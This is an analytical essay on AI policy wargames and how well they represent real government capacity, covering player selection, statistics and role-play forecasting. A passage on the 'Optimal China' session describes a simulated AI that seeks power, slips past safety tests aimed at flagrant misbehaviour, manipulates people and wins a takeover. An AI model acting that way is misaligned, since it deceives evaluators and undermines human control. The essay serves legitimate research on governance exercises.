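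The designers justify this assumption by pointing out that regulators have often lagged behind new technologies. Car safety rules took roughly a century to bring deaths down to about their lowest level, and social media went unregulated for more than a decade. Governments have sometimes acted faster. American law put atomic energy under government control in 1946, a year after the first bombs, and the National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines for gene splicing in 1976, about three years after the key experiments. In both cases, though, the government had paid for much of the research. Private companies are developing frontier AI, so cars and social media are probably the better comparison. The designers' assumption is therefore reasonable, but it is still an input to the game rather than a result.

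Seeing a government lag in one session is weak evidence that real governments are slow if the game's rules produce a lag almost regardless. Suppose a lag would appear in 90% of sessions if real governments are slow and in 85% if they are quick. Someone who started out 50% confident that governments are slow should then move to about 51%. More sessions would not help much, because they share the same rules. They also share facilitators, who helped design the game, regularly exchanged lessons and then wrote the paper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this pushes stories in particular directions. Facilitators filled in a record of events for only 17 of the 43 games, so accounts of the other 26 depend more heavily on memory.

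The rules left players free to decide whether to act early, so the games are better evidence about that. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, but in most sessions the government still acted too late. Players also rarely prioritized audits of AI companies, though many teams were deceiving one another. Because these were players' choices, they are better evidence of the will to act than of capacity. They are imperfect evidence even of will, because the game rewards states for spending their actions on military or cyber strength, and many players found it hard to think of good regulation.

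In some games, a government took strong action on AI safety early, then shifted its attention to other goals in later turns. This pattern is harder to attribute to the game's design, because nothing in the published rules requires it and a team that had already spent resources on a policy had good reason to protect it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that real governments might become complacent in the same way until an accident renews their attention. Because these games could easily have gone otherwise, a handful of them may be better evidence than the larger number in which companies moved faster than the government.

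RAND's exercises also start late. Smith and colleagues think the United States is unlikely to handle AGI mainly through policies made in advance and will more probably develop its policy through crises. Each scenario therefore opens with a crisis under way, so it cannot show a committee preventing that crisis. The AI Futures Project's late start has a similar effect. If the group is wrong to expect little government action before then, its government players are held back by inaction that a real government would have avoided.

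## Who plays the government

When an exercise has loose rules, a government can do whatever its players think of trying and the facilitator thinks would work, so it can't use a power that nobody at the table has heard of.

A larger government team is more likely to include someone who knows of a relevant law. Suppose one player in five knows that a certain law exists. A government team of three, which is typical of Intelligence Rising, has a 49% chance of including someone who can suggest using it (1 − 0.8^3), while a RAND committee of 12 has a 93% chance (1 − 0.8^12). These figures assume that each player's knowledge is independent of the others'. If all 12 took the same course or came from the same office, they would tend to know the same laws, and the larger group would have much less of an advantage.

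### The players in the published games

Most players came to Intelligence Rising by word of mouth. Five of the 43 games, with 20 to 60 players each, took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many of its members worry about AI. Existing groups arranged the other 38 games, which usually had eight to 12 players. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list seven games for university courses, seven for think tanks and charities, six for student groups, six for training courses outside universities, four for AI companies, three for academic groups, two for insurance companies and three for "other" clients. The named types of client include no government bodies. Twenty-one games took place in the UK and seven in the United States.

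In at least 10 games, more than half the players already worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. A government team drawn from these groups could probably explain a training run better than most real cabinets. It would be less likely to know how a ministry drafts a regulation or what happens when a company ignores one.

Players' knowledge of AI risk also grew between 2020 and 2024, so later games had better-informed governments. Real governments learned a good deal in those years too, but not necessarily at the same rate. Players with technical backgrounds concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to institutions and markets. Three engineers playing the White House may therefore make the American state look like a weak regulator only because they pay less attention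 to regulation.

RAND's groups varied more. Smith and colleagues describe who took part in the four runs of Robot Insurgency, where "principals" means officials of roughly cabinet rank and their deputies.

| Run | Current or former principals | Current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Share with government experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14% |
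| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 23% |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 8% |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

RAND first looked for officials whose current or last office dealt with AI policy. It then added officials from agencies whose national security work AGI might affect, people other invitees recommended, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. The participants were therefore probably better informed about AI than a real committee would be, since presidents don't choose cabinet members such as the treasury secretary for their knowledge of AI.

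RAND names the departments of War, State, Treasury and Commerce, along with the intelligence agencies, as sources of participants. It does not list Homeland Security or Energy, whose staff would do much of the work of protecting networks and the power grid. Participants from the listed agencies can judge fairly well whether Beijing would cooperate, but may have to guess how long it takes to disconnect a substation.

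RAND also asks for only "light roleplay", in which players speak for a department without imitating any real official. This keeps the discussion on policy but removes the vanity, rivalry and ignorance that slow real cabinets down.

### Officials who play themselves

Agencies also hold exercises for their own staff and invite companies, so real officials represent the government. In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that helps protect civilian networks, ran its first exercise on an attack involving an AI system. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, the four-hour exercise at Microsoft's offices in Virginia brought together more than 50 specialists from American and foreign government offices and from companies.

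One of the main things CISA learned was whom to call at each company when an AI system is attacked, and the companies learned whom to call in government. Role-play exercises rarely reveal that such contacts are missing. In Intelligence Rising, a president who needs to speak to Alphabet walks over to Alphabet's table, so even very well-informed outsiders would be unlikely to notice that the real government didn't know whom to call.

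On 27 April 2026 the US Army brought 14 senior technology executives, from companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to the Pentagon for half a day. In the scenario, an adversary in a future Indo-Pacific crisis uses AI to attack Army networks faster than human defenders can respond. The Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) reports that participants had to identify existing AI tools that could help, and that they also examined policies that might slow the tools' adoption. The head of Army Cyber Command left with 19 items for improvement, none of which was a specific product.

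The Army did not publish the 19 items, and CISA, as is its usual practice, did not disclose what incident it had simulated, so the people who know most about the state's weaknesses contribute little to the public evidence. The Army's choice of guests may also have affected what it heard, because executives who sell AI tools have a commercial reason to describe the Army's problems as ones that AI tools can solve. The Army had also asked for tools it could start testing within 30 to 90 days, a request poorly suited to problems that take years to fix, such as training enough people to run the networks.

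Even these exercises may not reach the people who would make the decisions. According to an article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, senior leaders seldom join emergency-response games, so "the wrong people are learning our lessons". The professionals who do take part rehearse the response thoroughly, then are confused and frustrated when political and social pressures take over in a prominent crisis. An exercise for mid-level staff can therefore accurately represent an agency's procedures and still overstate how closely the government would follow them.

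### Playing China and playing the president

Intelligence Rising's facilitators found that their mostly Western players were more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones, but doubted that this comfort made the portrayals more accurate.

China comes across as more capable than the United States. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it as relatively rational and consistent in reducing the worst risks, and usually more predictable. Its players put research effort into AI safety, or have Tencent do so, and raise safety with American companies. They take the subject at least as seriously as the American team.

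Some evidence supports this picture. Since 2023, Chinese regulators have required companies to register generative AI services with the government before offering them to the public, and no American agency has a comparable power. But the Chinese state also changes course abruptly. In December 2022, after defending its strict Covid controls for almost three years, it dropped most of them within a few weeks, before hospitals were ready.

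The players' own views may explain much of China's good record. A Chinese team faces no elections, and its company usually cooperates, so little stops the players from doing what they think is wise. Many of them joined the game because they were worried about AI risk. The team with the fewest domestic obstacles would then act most like an AI safety researcher thinks a good government should, regardless of how Beijing would really act.

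These games helped change the facilitators' minds. They write that they have grown more accepting of China "winning" an AI race, especially if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states. None of the games took place in China, and the facilitators would have better grounds for their view if people who had worked in or closely studied the Chinese government had played its role.

Even US citizens had trouble playing their own government. When a dice roll changes the party in the White House, the same two or three people must play the other party's president, and they were not good at switching quickly. The facilitators report that a change from a Democrat to a Republican usually damaged trust and existing agreements. Portrayals of Republican presidents varied widely, which the facilitators take as a sign of how uncertain the real behaviour of a Republican president would be. The variety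 may also reflect who was playing. The published list of games doesn't record players' politics, but students and effective altruists in Britain are unlikely to include many Republicans.

A portrayal like this can change how capable the state appears. Suppose the American team passes an inspection law in the first round and then goes through two elections, each with a 50% chance of changing the party in power. The law has a 25% chance of surviving both elections if players assume that every new party repeals it, and a 56% chance if they assume that only half would. With the same rules and dice, the second assumption makes the United States more than twice as likely to keep a long-term policy.

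The real record lies somewhere between these assumptions. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, but his administration kept the government's AI testing body under a new name. A player relying on a caricature of either party would probably have abolished the testing body or left it untouched.

Caricature is a familiar problem in wargaming. In *Wargames as Data*, Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) warn that players representing Washington or Beijing may act out their preconceptions of the country instead of engaging with the dilemma. Even in SIGNAL, a nuclear wargame set in an invented world, players treated the large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, although the map had no such labels.

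Designers of other wargames avoid part of the problem by inventing countries and supplying the facts about them. Designers of AI exercises could do the same to study how leaders behave in a race, but not to study what the United States can do, because an invented country has only the laws and agencies its designers give it.

### Experts, officers and students

Nobody seems to have run the same AI exercise with both officials and outsiders under controlled conditions. RAND's four runs come closest, but RAND adjusted the scenario between them. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) notes that organisers often run a wargame only once, usually with similar players. Recruiting real decision-makers for direct study is also extremely difficult, according to Hafner-Burton's *Elite Decisionmaking and International Law*.

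The broadest evidence comes from experiments outside wargaming. In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 26 studies in which researchers ran the same experiment on political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers, and on ordinary people. Each experiment varied some part of a situation and measured the effect on people's answers. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) checked the result in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*. Of 162 comparisons, 39 showed a statistically significant difference between elites and the public, and 19 (about 12%) still did after a correction for the number of tests.

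This is only limited evidence that an exercise with students or volunteers might do nearly as well as one with ministers, because most of the experiments barely affected anyone. Guntermann and Lenz excluded comparisons that were not political or not real tests. Of the remaining 139, only 28 showed a significant effect on the public and 30 on elites. If a change in the scenario affects neither group, the groups will look alike even if they really differ. The public reacted differently from elites to 19 (63%) of the 30 changes that did affect elites.

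The 63% figure is probably too high. Elite samples are often small, so some of their large effects are flukes, and selecting only large effects tends to pick out cases where the two groups differ by chance. The true rate for changes that matter to people could be well above 12% and well below 63%.

Kertzer also found that the foreign policy views of elites and the public were much more alike after he adjusted for demographic characteristics. The correlation in 2016 was 0.38 before adjustment, while the adjusted correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.90 across the years. Players who are mostly young, educated and well-off might therefore differ from a cross-section of the public for reasons unrelated to expertise, and from a real cabinet because of their age as well as their inexperience.

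Some smaller studies found clearer differences between professionals and students. Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006), in *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World*, gave military officers and university students the same counterterrorism problem. More than 90% of the officers recommended doing something, while over a third of the students recommended doing nothing. If this difference carries over to exercises, a government played by students will seem more passive than one played by officers, and an organiser could mistake the students' caution for a state's inability to act.

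*Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (2017) deals more directly with building capacity. Players invested in defences that took time to become effective, while attacks arrived unpredictably. The experiment compared 38 professionals at a conference in Massachusetts, who had an average of 15 years' experience, with students who had none. Each group had ten minutes and could repeat the simulation as often as it liked. The professionals understood the delays no better than the students did, but over repeated attempts they were better at learning to invest before an attack came.

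Most people who play an AI exercise play it once. If the finding applies to them, experienced officials will start building an inspectorate about as late as other first-time players, and organisers would see the value of their experience only if they played again. Intelligence Rising's government teams acted late in most games. It would be interesting to know how teams of returning players did.

Expertise doesn't make players sceptical of their briefings. In a nuclear crisis game with 580 players, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, gave some teams a cyberweapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command systems. They found that the main danger was teams' overconfidence in the weapon, which encouraged more aggressive attack plans. The game's archive record, Schneider's *International Crisis Stability War Game*, lists players from government, the military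 and industry as well as students. A government player in an AI exercise whose briefing grants control over chip exports could easily be overconfident in that power too.

Survey results may not carry over to games. Andrew Reddie and Bethany Goldblum used the game SIGNAL and a survey experiment to ask whether specialised nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. The survey suggested that they do, but the game did not clearly repeat the result. Early evidence suggests that language models are not a good way to study different kinds of player. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with teams simulated by language models, and the models of the time played much the same whether their characters were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths.

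These studies mostly gave every participant the same facts and a fixed set of options, so participants didn't need to know which laws or agencies a state has. The results support using students and volunteers to explore what leaders might choose from a list. An open exercise also tests whether players can think of the options themselves, and there a procurement lawyer and a philosophy student are likely to differ much more than the figure of 12% of comparisons suggests.

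### Informed amateurs and cautious officials

Players who understand AI risk and want to reduce it could easily make governments look too good. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw at least one team push for AI safety in almost every game, and they suspect that players' personal views were sometimes the reason. A real president who had never heard of alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) would need weeks of briefings to understand as much as these players do at the start.

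But players didn't always act on their concerns once they had a role. In almost all games, the facilitator offered teams about to deploy the most advanced AI the option to delay for safety. No team took it, although many players worried about this danger outside the game. Most of those teams were companies under pressure from rivals, so this is only indirect evidence about governments. Still, some government players kept discussing misinformation and data rules while companies were automating jobs on a large scale. Roles and rules seem to have influenced decisions more than the players' own concerns did.

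Ignorance of the state's tools has the opposite effect, making the simulated government weaker than the real one. In 2019 the US committee that reviews foreign investments got the Chinese owner of the dating app Grindr to agree to sell it, on national security grounds. Few AI researchers would think of that committee when a foreign investor buys into an AI laboratory, and few would have thought of the procurement laws that the Pentagon used against Anthropic.

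Such players may not notice what they are missing. *Wargame players don't know that they don't know* (Downes-Martin, 2009) applies a finding from psychology to games about new ideas: people in the least competent quarter tend to place themselves in the second-highest quarter. Some of this is a statistical effect, since people who do badly on a test through bad luck will rate themselves above their score. Even so, a confident team that has overlooked many of the state's powers may report that it tried everything.

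According to the same work, the most competent people slightly underrate themselves and overrate their colleagues. An official who knows how slowly her own agency moves may assume that other agencies are faster. A committee with one person from each department could then overstate what the government can do, because each member would doubt only their own department. Senior players are not exempt from bias, and Downes-Martin (2012) observes in *Your boss, players and sponsor* that they, like most people, read warnings about it as applying to everyone else.

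Officials have still seen orders fail, an experience that no briefing can supply. But there is little evidence that this experience changes what an exercise finds. In Robot Insurgency, the doubts about shutting down machines arose in all four runs, including the one with a single official among 12 players. Analysts who study government may already know its best-known weaknesses, and an official's knowledge may matter more for obscure details, such as which office is authorized to sign an order at night.

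Loyalty to an agency can lead officials to overstate or understate what it can do. An official who fears losing responsibilities to a rival department may say that everything is under control. One who wants a larger budget has a reason to stress how little the agency can do, and RAND's exercises may encourage such claims because they collect lists of missing capabilities. Former officials have less to gain from either answer, but they remember their agencies as they were when they left, and on frontier AI that knowledge may be out of date within a year or two.

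Letchford and colleagues briefly suggest anonymity as one remedy, because nobody expects the anonymous players in the online version of SIGNAL to represent their organisations. RAND could ask each official, before the discussion starts, to write down privately how likely an order is to work, for their own department and for the others. If officials rated their own departments well below the others, the committee's shared estimate would probably be too high.

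## Varying government capacity on purpose

An organiser who doesn't know how capable a real government would be can run the same game several times, vary the government's strength, and compare the results. Elizabeth Bartels, a RAND researcher who has studied policy game design, called this an "alternative conditions" game in 2020. It is one of four types in Bartels's scheme. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes the scheme as sorting games by whether they help people understand a problem or address it, and by whether research on the problem is at an early or a mature stage.

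| | Early research | Mature research |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the problem | Systems exploration | Alternative conditions |
| Address the problem | Innovation | Evaluation |

Most sessions of Intelligence Rising and the Day After AGI series are closest to systems exploration, because their organisers are still finding out which parts of the problem matter. An alternative-conditions game needs a more specific hypothesis, such as that a government able to trace an AI attack quickly would respond less aggressively. Smith and colleagues could test this with their proposed change to Robot Insurgency.

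A comparison between weaker and stronger governments can still be accurate when the facilitator makes some kinds of mistakes. Suppose better inspectors would raise a state's chance of halting a training run from 30% to 60%, and a facilitator who is too generous to presidents adds 20 percentage points to both. The chances in the game are then 50% and 80%, which are both too high but still 30 points apart. The comparison stops working if the facilitator lets nearly every order succeed, because then the stronger government has no room to do better.

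### A capable America and a capable China

The AI Futures Project has come closest to deliberately varying the capacity of a whole government. In each of two sessions, one state was far more competent and far more worried about AI than the players expected the real one to be. A participant in both sessions later described them without revealing who played which role.

In the first session, the United States was the unusual state. Its executive led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, the pause held, and the humans won easily. The scenario resembled Plan A, the group's proposal for how governments should handle advanced AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* introduces the published version as a recommendation, not a prediction. In that version, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

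In the second session, "Optimal China", China's government was the competent and worried one. It regarded both a catastrophe caused by AI and American dominance of AI as unacceptable. Companies, safety advocates and Europe behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality. China sought a treaty to pause AI but didn't get one, and the AIs won easily.

The participant attributed this mainly to the United States' greater leverage, which came from having more computing power and more influence abroad. Even in the first session, where Washington proposed the deal, China couldn't persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the Americans. In Optimal China, even if Beijing led on safety and put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power, it had nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that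 didn't care about an AI takeover. Beijing also had little time, since the game began about nine months before superintelligence.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, agreed that China's position was rough but thought its players could have been bolder. He wanted to try again with a China that pushed harder for an early deal.

### Competence, will, leverage and time

The two games differed in more than which state was competent, so it is hard to tell why they ended differently. A rough calculation with invented numbers suggests that American will mattered a lot. Suppose the future is worth 100 points to whoever wins the AI race, the United States has an 80% chance of winning, and an AI takeover leaves both countries with nothing. A pause removes the takeover risk and splits the points equally. Racing is worth, to each country, 100 × its chance of winning × the chance of avoiding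 a takeover.

| Government | Chance of winning the race | Takeover risk it perceives | Value of racing | Prefers an equal split? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unworried United States | 80% | 10% | 72 | No |
| Worried United States | 80% | 50% | 40 | Yes |
| Unworried China | 20% | 10% | 18 | Yes |
| Worried China | 20% | 50% | 10 | Yes |

China accepts the equal split whether or not it is worried, because it expects to lose the race. The United States, which has most of the leverage, refuses the split unless it is more worried.

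The calculation also gives some support to Kokotajlo's reply. An unworried American president would refuse 50 points but should accept 75, and the remaining 25 would be more than the 10 that a worried China expects from racing. A bolder Chinese team could have offered a split like this in the first month. But the scenario required the Chinese team to regard American dominance as unacceptable, which seems to rule out the concession most likely to work.

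How much time governments have depends partly on their leverage. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, estimates that cutting the computing power available for AI research tenfold would make the final acceleration towards superintelligence about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. A nine-month acceleration would then last about four and a half years. An American president who can make American companies cut their research computing can therefore gain time. China can't gain time in the same way because most of the chips are outside China.

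We learn least from the games about competence, because they made each favoured government both more competent and more worried. The most useful missing case is a worried government no more competent than today's, which might well sign a treaty it can't enforce. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the published Plan A seeks declarations and hardware changes covering about 99% of the world's AI computing power, although by the project's own assessment, many of the systems needed to check them don't exist. If the game's facilitator assumed that similar checks worked, the easy American win came partly from that assumption.

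The AI Futures Project acknowledges this weakness, writing that it knows much more about AI than about the politics of AI. It invites others to write versions of Plan A that change its assumptions, and suggests one that mainly limits computing power instead of algorithms, which would be easier to enforce. Playing both versions with the same American government would show how much a plan's success depends on officials doing something difficult. This may be easier than convincingly portraying a more competent or less competent White House.

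The AIs may also have differed between the sessions. In Optimal China, the AI player drew the AI's goals from a range that included good and bad ones, and got an AI that sought power within some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed this because they mostly looked for flagrant misbehaviour that this AI would never have engaged in. The AI was also very persuasive and used conflicts between people to advance its goals. Even a capable Chinese government could have done little to fix American companies' tests, and the same Chinese strategy might have looked adequate if the AI had had better goals.

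Chance could also explain much of the difference between the two games. If every game had an even chance of ending well whichever government was competent, a win followed by a loss would happen a quarter of the time. Both results were lopsided, and the participant gave a plausible reason for each, so the games are stronger evidence than two coin tosses. Still, they are better for suggesting what to test than for testing it. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, a guide for officials who commission games, notes that focused questions often produce specific hypotheses. A good one here is that China failed because it started late, which the group could test by replaying Optimal China from two years earlier and changing nothing else.

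### The policy tree

Games of Intelligence Rising from before and after 2023 could provide a larger comparison, because that year its designers added the policy tree, a menu of ways to govern frontier AI. If teams with the menu regulate earlier, governments in the older games were slow partly because players didn't know what a state can do. Otherwise, the delay more likely comes from race pressure or from a scoring system that rewards military and cyber strength.

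Gruetzemacher and colleagues left the games with the tree out of their 2025 analysis in *Futures*, and nobody seems to have published results from those games since. The exclusion made sense for a study of what 43 similar games had in common, but it removed the only deliberate change to what government players know about their own powers.

Games from before and after 2023 are hard to compare directly because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and later players knew more about AI. The older version stayed in use until July 2024, so the designers could compare games from the six months or more when both versions were running. Even then, facilitators might have used the tree with policy professionals and the older game with students. Choosing the version by coin toss before each session would prevent this.

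The tree may also do more than inform players. A menu full of regulations can lead players to think they are supposed to regulate, and a facilitator may approve a policy printed on a card more quickly than one a player has just made up. Some control groups could therefore receive a menu of the same length about military or industrial policy. If their governments also became more active, though not in regulating AI, the menu itself would be prompting players to act.

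### How many games it takes

Suppose an organiser wants to know whether better inspectors raise a government's success rate from 30% to 60%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is. These choices supply the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula, and 0.45 is the average of the two success rates:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 42

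The organiser needs about 42 games with ordinary inspectors and 42 with better ones, or 84 in all. Smaller effects need far more.

| Success rate with ordinary inspectors | Success rate with better inspectors | Games needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | 163 |
| 30% | 60% | 42 |
| 30% | 75% | 19 |
| 30% | 90% | 10 |

The published analysis of Intelligence Rising covers 43 games over nearly four years. At that pace, 84 games would take about seven and a half years, and real governments would change during that time.

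RAND could run a single scenario 84 times. Girven reported in autumn 2025 that the team had completed its 52 runs over the previous year, and at that pace 84 runs would take about 19 months and roughly 2,300 hours of players' time. RAND instead spread its runs over nine scenarios, an average of fewer than six each. That was reasonable for a team looking for unknown problems, but it leaves too few runs of any scenario to compare stronger and weaker governments. Two Moonshots, for example, had six runs. Even if three groups with a stronger government had all succeeded and three with a weaker one had all failed, a split that perfect would occur by chance 10% of the time.

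Researchers usually run more games by moving play online. SIGNAL's developers built a browser version of the nuclear wargame because experiments need many games. *Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021) reports that the game attracted thousands of players but needed three online at once, and many people complained of waiting several minutes without getting a game. Staff took turns on "play duty", logging in whenever a lone visitor appeared.

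SIGNAL's fixed rules also limited players' moves and the possible outcomes, so it needed no adjudicator. Such rules suit a study of when leaders escalate a war, but in a study of government capacity they would remove much of what the organiser wants to observe, because the designer decides in advance how often an inspector card succeeds. Organisers of an online version of the AI Futures Project's exercise would face the same choice between many games with fixed powers and fewer games with open ones.

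Organisers can save effort by studying players' decisions instead of how games end. In Two Moonshots, recommendations depended on how much time players thought was left. RAND could tell half the members of a committee that China expects AGI in 12 months and the other half that it expects AGI in 36, and have everyone write down a recommendation before the discussion begins. Each person would then count separately, so 84 people, or seven committees of 12, would be enough to detect a difference between 30% and 60% in the share making a given recommendation. Answers collected after the discussion would be closer to one observation per committee, because members influence one another. This method would show what officials want to do with more time, but not whether a government could use that time well.

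The organisers would also have to choose the main outcome in advance. An analyst who tests ten independent outcomes at the 5% level has about a 40% chance of finding at least one difference when none exists (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40). Wargame reports that list many themes carry this risk, especially if the analysts choose the important themes afterwards.

### Language models as players

Language models could play many games quickly. At IQT Labs, part of a non-profit investor that works with American intelligence agencies, Hogan and Brennen built Snow Globe, a system in which models play open-ended wargames. One model acts as moderator and the others play, each with a "persona", a short description of its outlook and goals. Players can write any move. The moderator then combines the moves into a story of what happened, following an instruction to "include unexpected consequences". The system takes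 less than a minute to play a short tabletop exercise about an AI failure that might take a small group of people twenty minutes.

Hogan and Brennen used a crisis between two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, which both want the same province, to test whether personas matter. The dove personas put peace first, while the hawk personas put the national goal first, even if that meant starting a war. Each combination played 20 games, each consisting of a single one-year move.

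| Azuristan | Crimsonia | Games that ended in armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | Dove | 1 of 20 |
| Dove | Hawk | 4 of 20 |
| Hawk | Hawk | 14 of 20 |

The jump from four to 14 is very unlikely to be chance, while the rise from one to four could easily be. Both governments had the same powers throughout, so the experiment varied their will rather than their capacity. An organiser could as easily keep the personas the same and vary what the countries' ministries can do. If each game took a minute, even the 326 games needed to tell a 30% rate from a 45% rate would take less than six hours.

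The result is less impressive than it looks, however, because a persona that permits starting a war gives the model most of the answer. The test therefore partly measures whether the model follows instructions. Hogan and Brennen warn against putting much trust in the raw probabilities. As with an AI game master, running a thousand games would only measure one model's assumptions more precisely.

The best check is to have people and models play the same game. In the experiment with 214 national security experts described earlier, models chose from fixed lists and played much the same whatever background they were given. Hogan and Brennen think the contrast with their own result suggests that open-ended games bring out personas better, but the much blunter instructions given to their hawks and doves could also explain it. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking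 in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) compared a human security council with an AI one. The humans escalated, while the AI played defensively. The AI also suggested a wide range of actions, including some the humans would have adopted had they thought of them, but it sometimes ignored specific questions. Like Plan A and Optimal China, this comparison is limited by its reliance on a single crisis.

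*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), published in the CIA's journal, reports a similar pull towards caution. A small open model, Mistral 7B, often drifted towards diplomatic negotiation even when its persona called for something else. The larger GPT-3.5 did this less. Personas the team tailored to individual people were also surprisingly alike. A government played by such a model would use fewer of its coercive powers than a determined president would, and an organiser might conclude that the state lacks them. Repeated games would also vary too little, so the results would look more certain than they should.

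Newer models are much more capable than these and probably stick to their personas better, which would reduce the drift. But even a faithful portrayal depends on how the persona is written. If an organiser describes the American president as competent, the model will probably not simulate administrative mistakes such as lost paperwork.

A model's tendency to make things up is harder to fix because the games rely on it. Both Snow Globe papers treat it as useful, since a wargame needs plausible events that nobody planned. In a game about government capacity, it can also produce an emergency statute or an inspection agency that doesn't exist, and a moderator running on the same model may accept it. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues) describes open-ended wargames as ones where players state their moves, and adjudicators propose outcomes, in ordinary language. A model can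 take either role, so its errors about governments can enter through both moves and outcomes. Organisers could avoid some of these errors by giving the moderator a fixed list of real laws and agencies and rejecting any move that relies on something else.

A model's connection to its role may also affect how it plays. In *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* (Ghiberdic and Zoe L, 2026), four AI companies compete in yearly rounds, with Claude playing Anthropic, GPT playing OpenAI, and so on. All the players are companies, so American and Chinese policy forms the background. If one of these models played an added government, it would be deciding whether to restrain its own maker. Organisers could swap the models between roles to see whether the government is stricter with a company when a rival's model plays the government.

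Models may be more useful as assistants to human players. In a game that Brennan and colleagues ran in April 2025, six people each worked with an AI assistant, and three-quarters of those who answered a survey said it had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. That share and the average rating of 4.25 out of 5 are only possible if four of the six answered, so three people said this. Still, an assistant could tell outsiders who play governments about laws they don't know about. Giving assistants to half the government teams in Intelligence Rising would test this in much the same way as the policy tree.

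Simulated games could also help organisers decide which human games to run. Organisers could have models play hundreds of games for each of the sixteen combinations of high and low competence, will, leverage and time, then recruit people to play the two combinations whose results differ most in a way that matters. If the human results differed by about as much, the organisers would have some reason to trust the models' results for the other fourteen.

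## Comparing exercises with what governments later did

Even if models and human players behaved alike in every game, both could be wrong about real governments. Comparing exercises with real events is a better check. As far as anyone knows, no government has ever halted a training run, so the comparison has to rely on old disputes, pandemics, and events in the two years since Intelligence Rising's designers published the patterns in their games.

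### Does role-play predict decisions?

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, whose experiments Avin and colleagues cite, tested whether acting out a conflict helps people predict how it ends. They chose real conflicts, including a nurses' strike and a hostile takeover, disguised the names, and listed possible outcomes for each. Some participants read the description and picked the outcome they thought most likely. Others took the parts of the people involved and argued until they reached a decision, which counted as their forecast.

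One of the conflicts in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) was between governments. In 1975 Syria was filling the reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, which cut the flow of water to Iraq. Both countries massed troops on their border until Saudi Arabia called them to a meeting. Participants had to choose between Iraq declaring war, Iraq attacking the dam, and Syria releasing more water, which is what happened. Nine of ten role-playing groups chose correctly, compared with six of eight game theorists and about half of the students who used their judgment alone.

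The table gives average results across eight conflicts (nine for the imagined roles).

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 28% |
| Students judging alone | 31% |
| Game theorists | 31% |
| Experts judging alone | 32% |
| Students imagining themselves in a role | 33% |
| Students acting out the conflict | 62% |

The experts' figure comes from *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004), which collected forecasts from specialists in fields such as industrial relations and conflict management. Experience didn't help them, as those with less than five years of it were right 36% of the time and the others 29%. *Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2009) tested the common advice to put yourself in the other person's shoes. This barely beat guessing, even among naval postgraduates, so the benefit seems to come from the interaction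 between players.

The academics, students and managers whom Green surveyed expected role-play to be right 40% of the time and game theorists 50%. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes an exercise in which executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, role-played the firms in a newly divided market. The players behaved so differently from what the executives expected that the executives ignored the exercise. The role-play turned out to be right, and the company lost money.

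A single session is still an unreliable forecast. Role-playing groups were right 90% of the time about the dam but only 29% of the time about a protest by Dutch artists who wanted government support. When Green combined all the groups' forecasts for each conflict, the combined forecasts were right about seven of the eight.

These results are hard to apply to AI exercises because players chose from a list of outcomes. Green and Armstrong knew how each conflict had ended, so the three to six options always included the true outcome, and no player could choose something impossible. A player acting as president in Intelligence Rising has no such list. The decisions were also easy to carry out, such as an employer agreeing to a pay rise. The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence of what a government would want to do, but not of what it could do.

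### A pandemic rehearsed in advance

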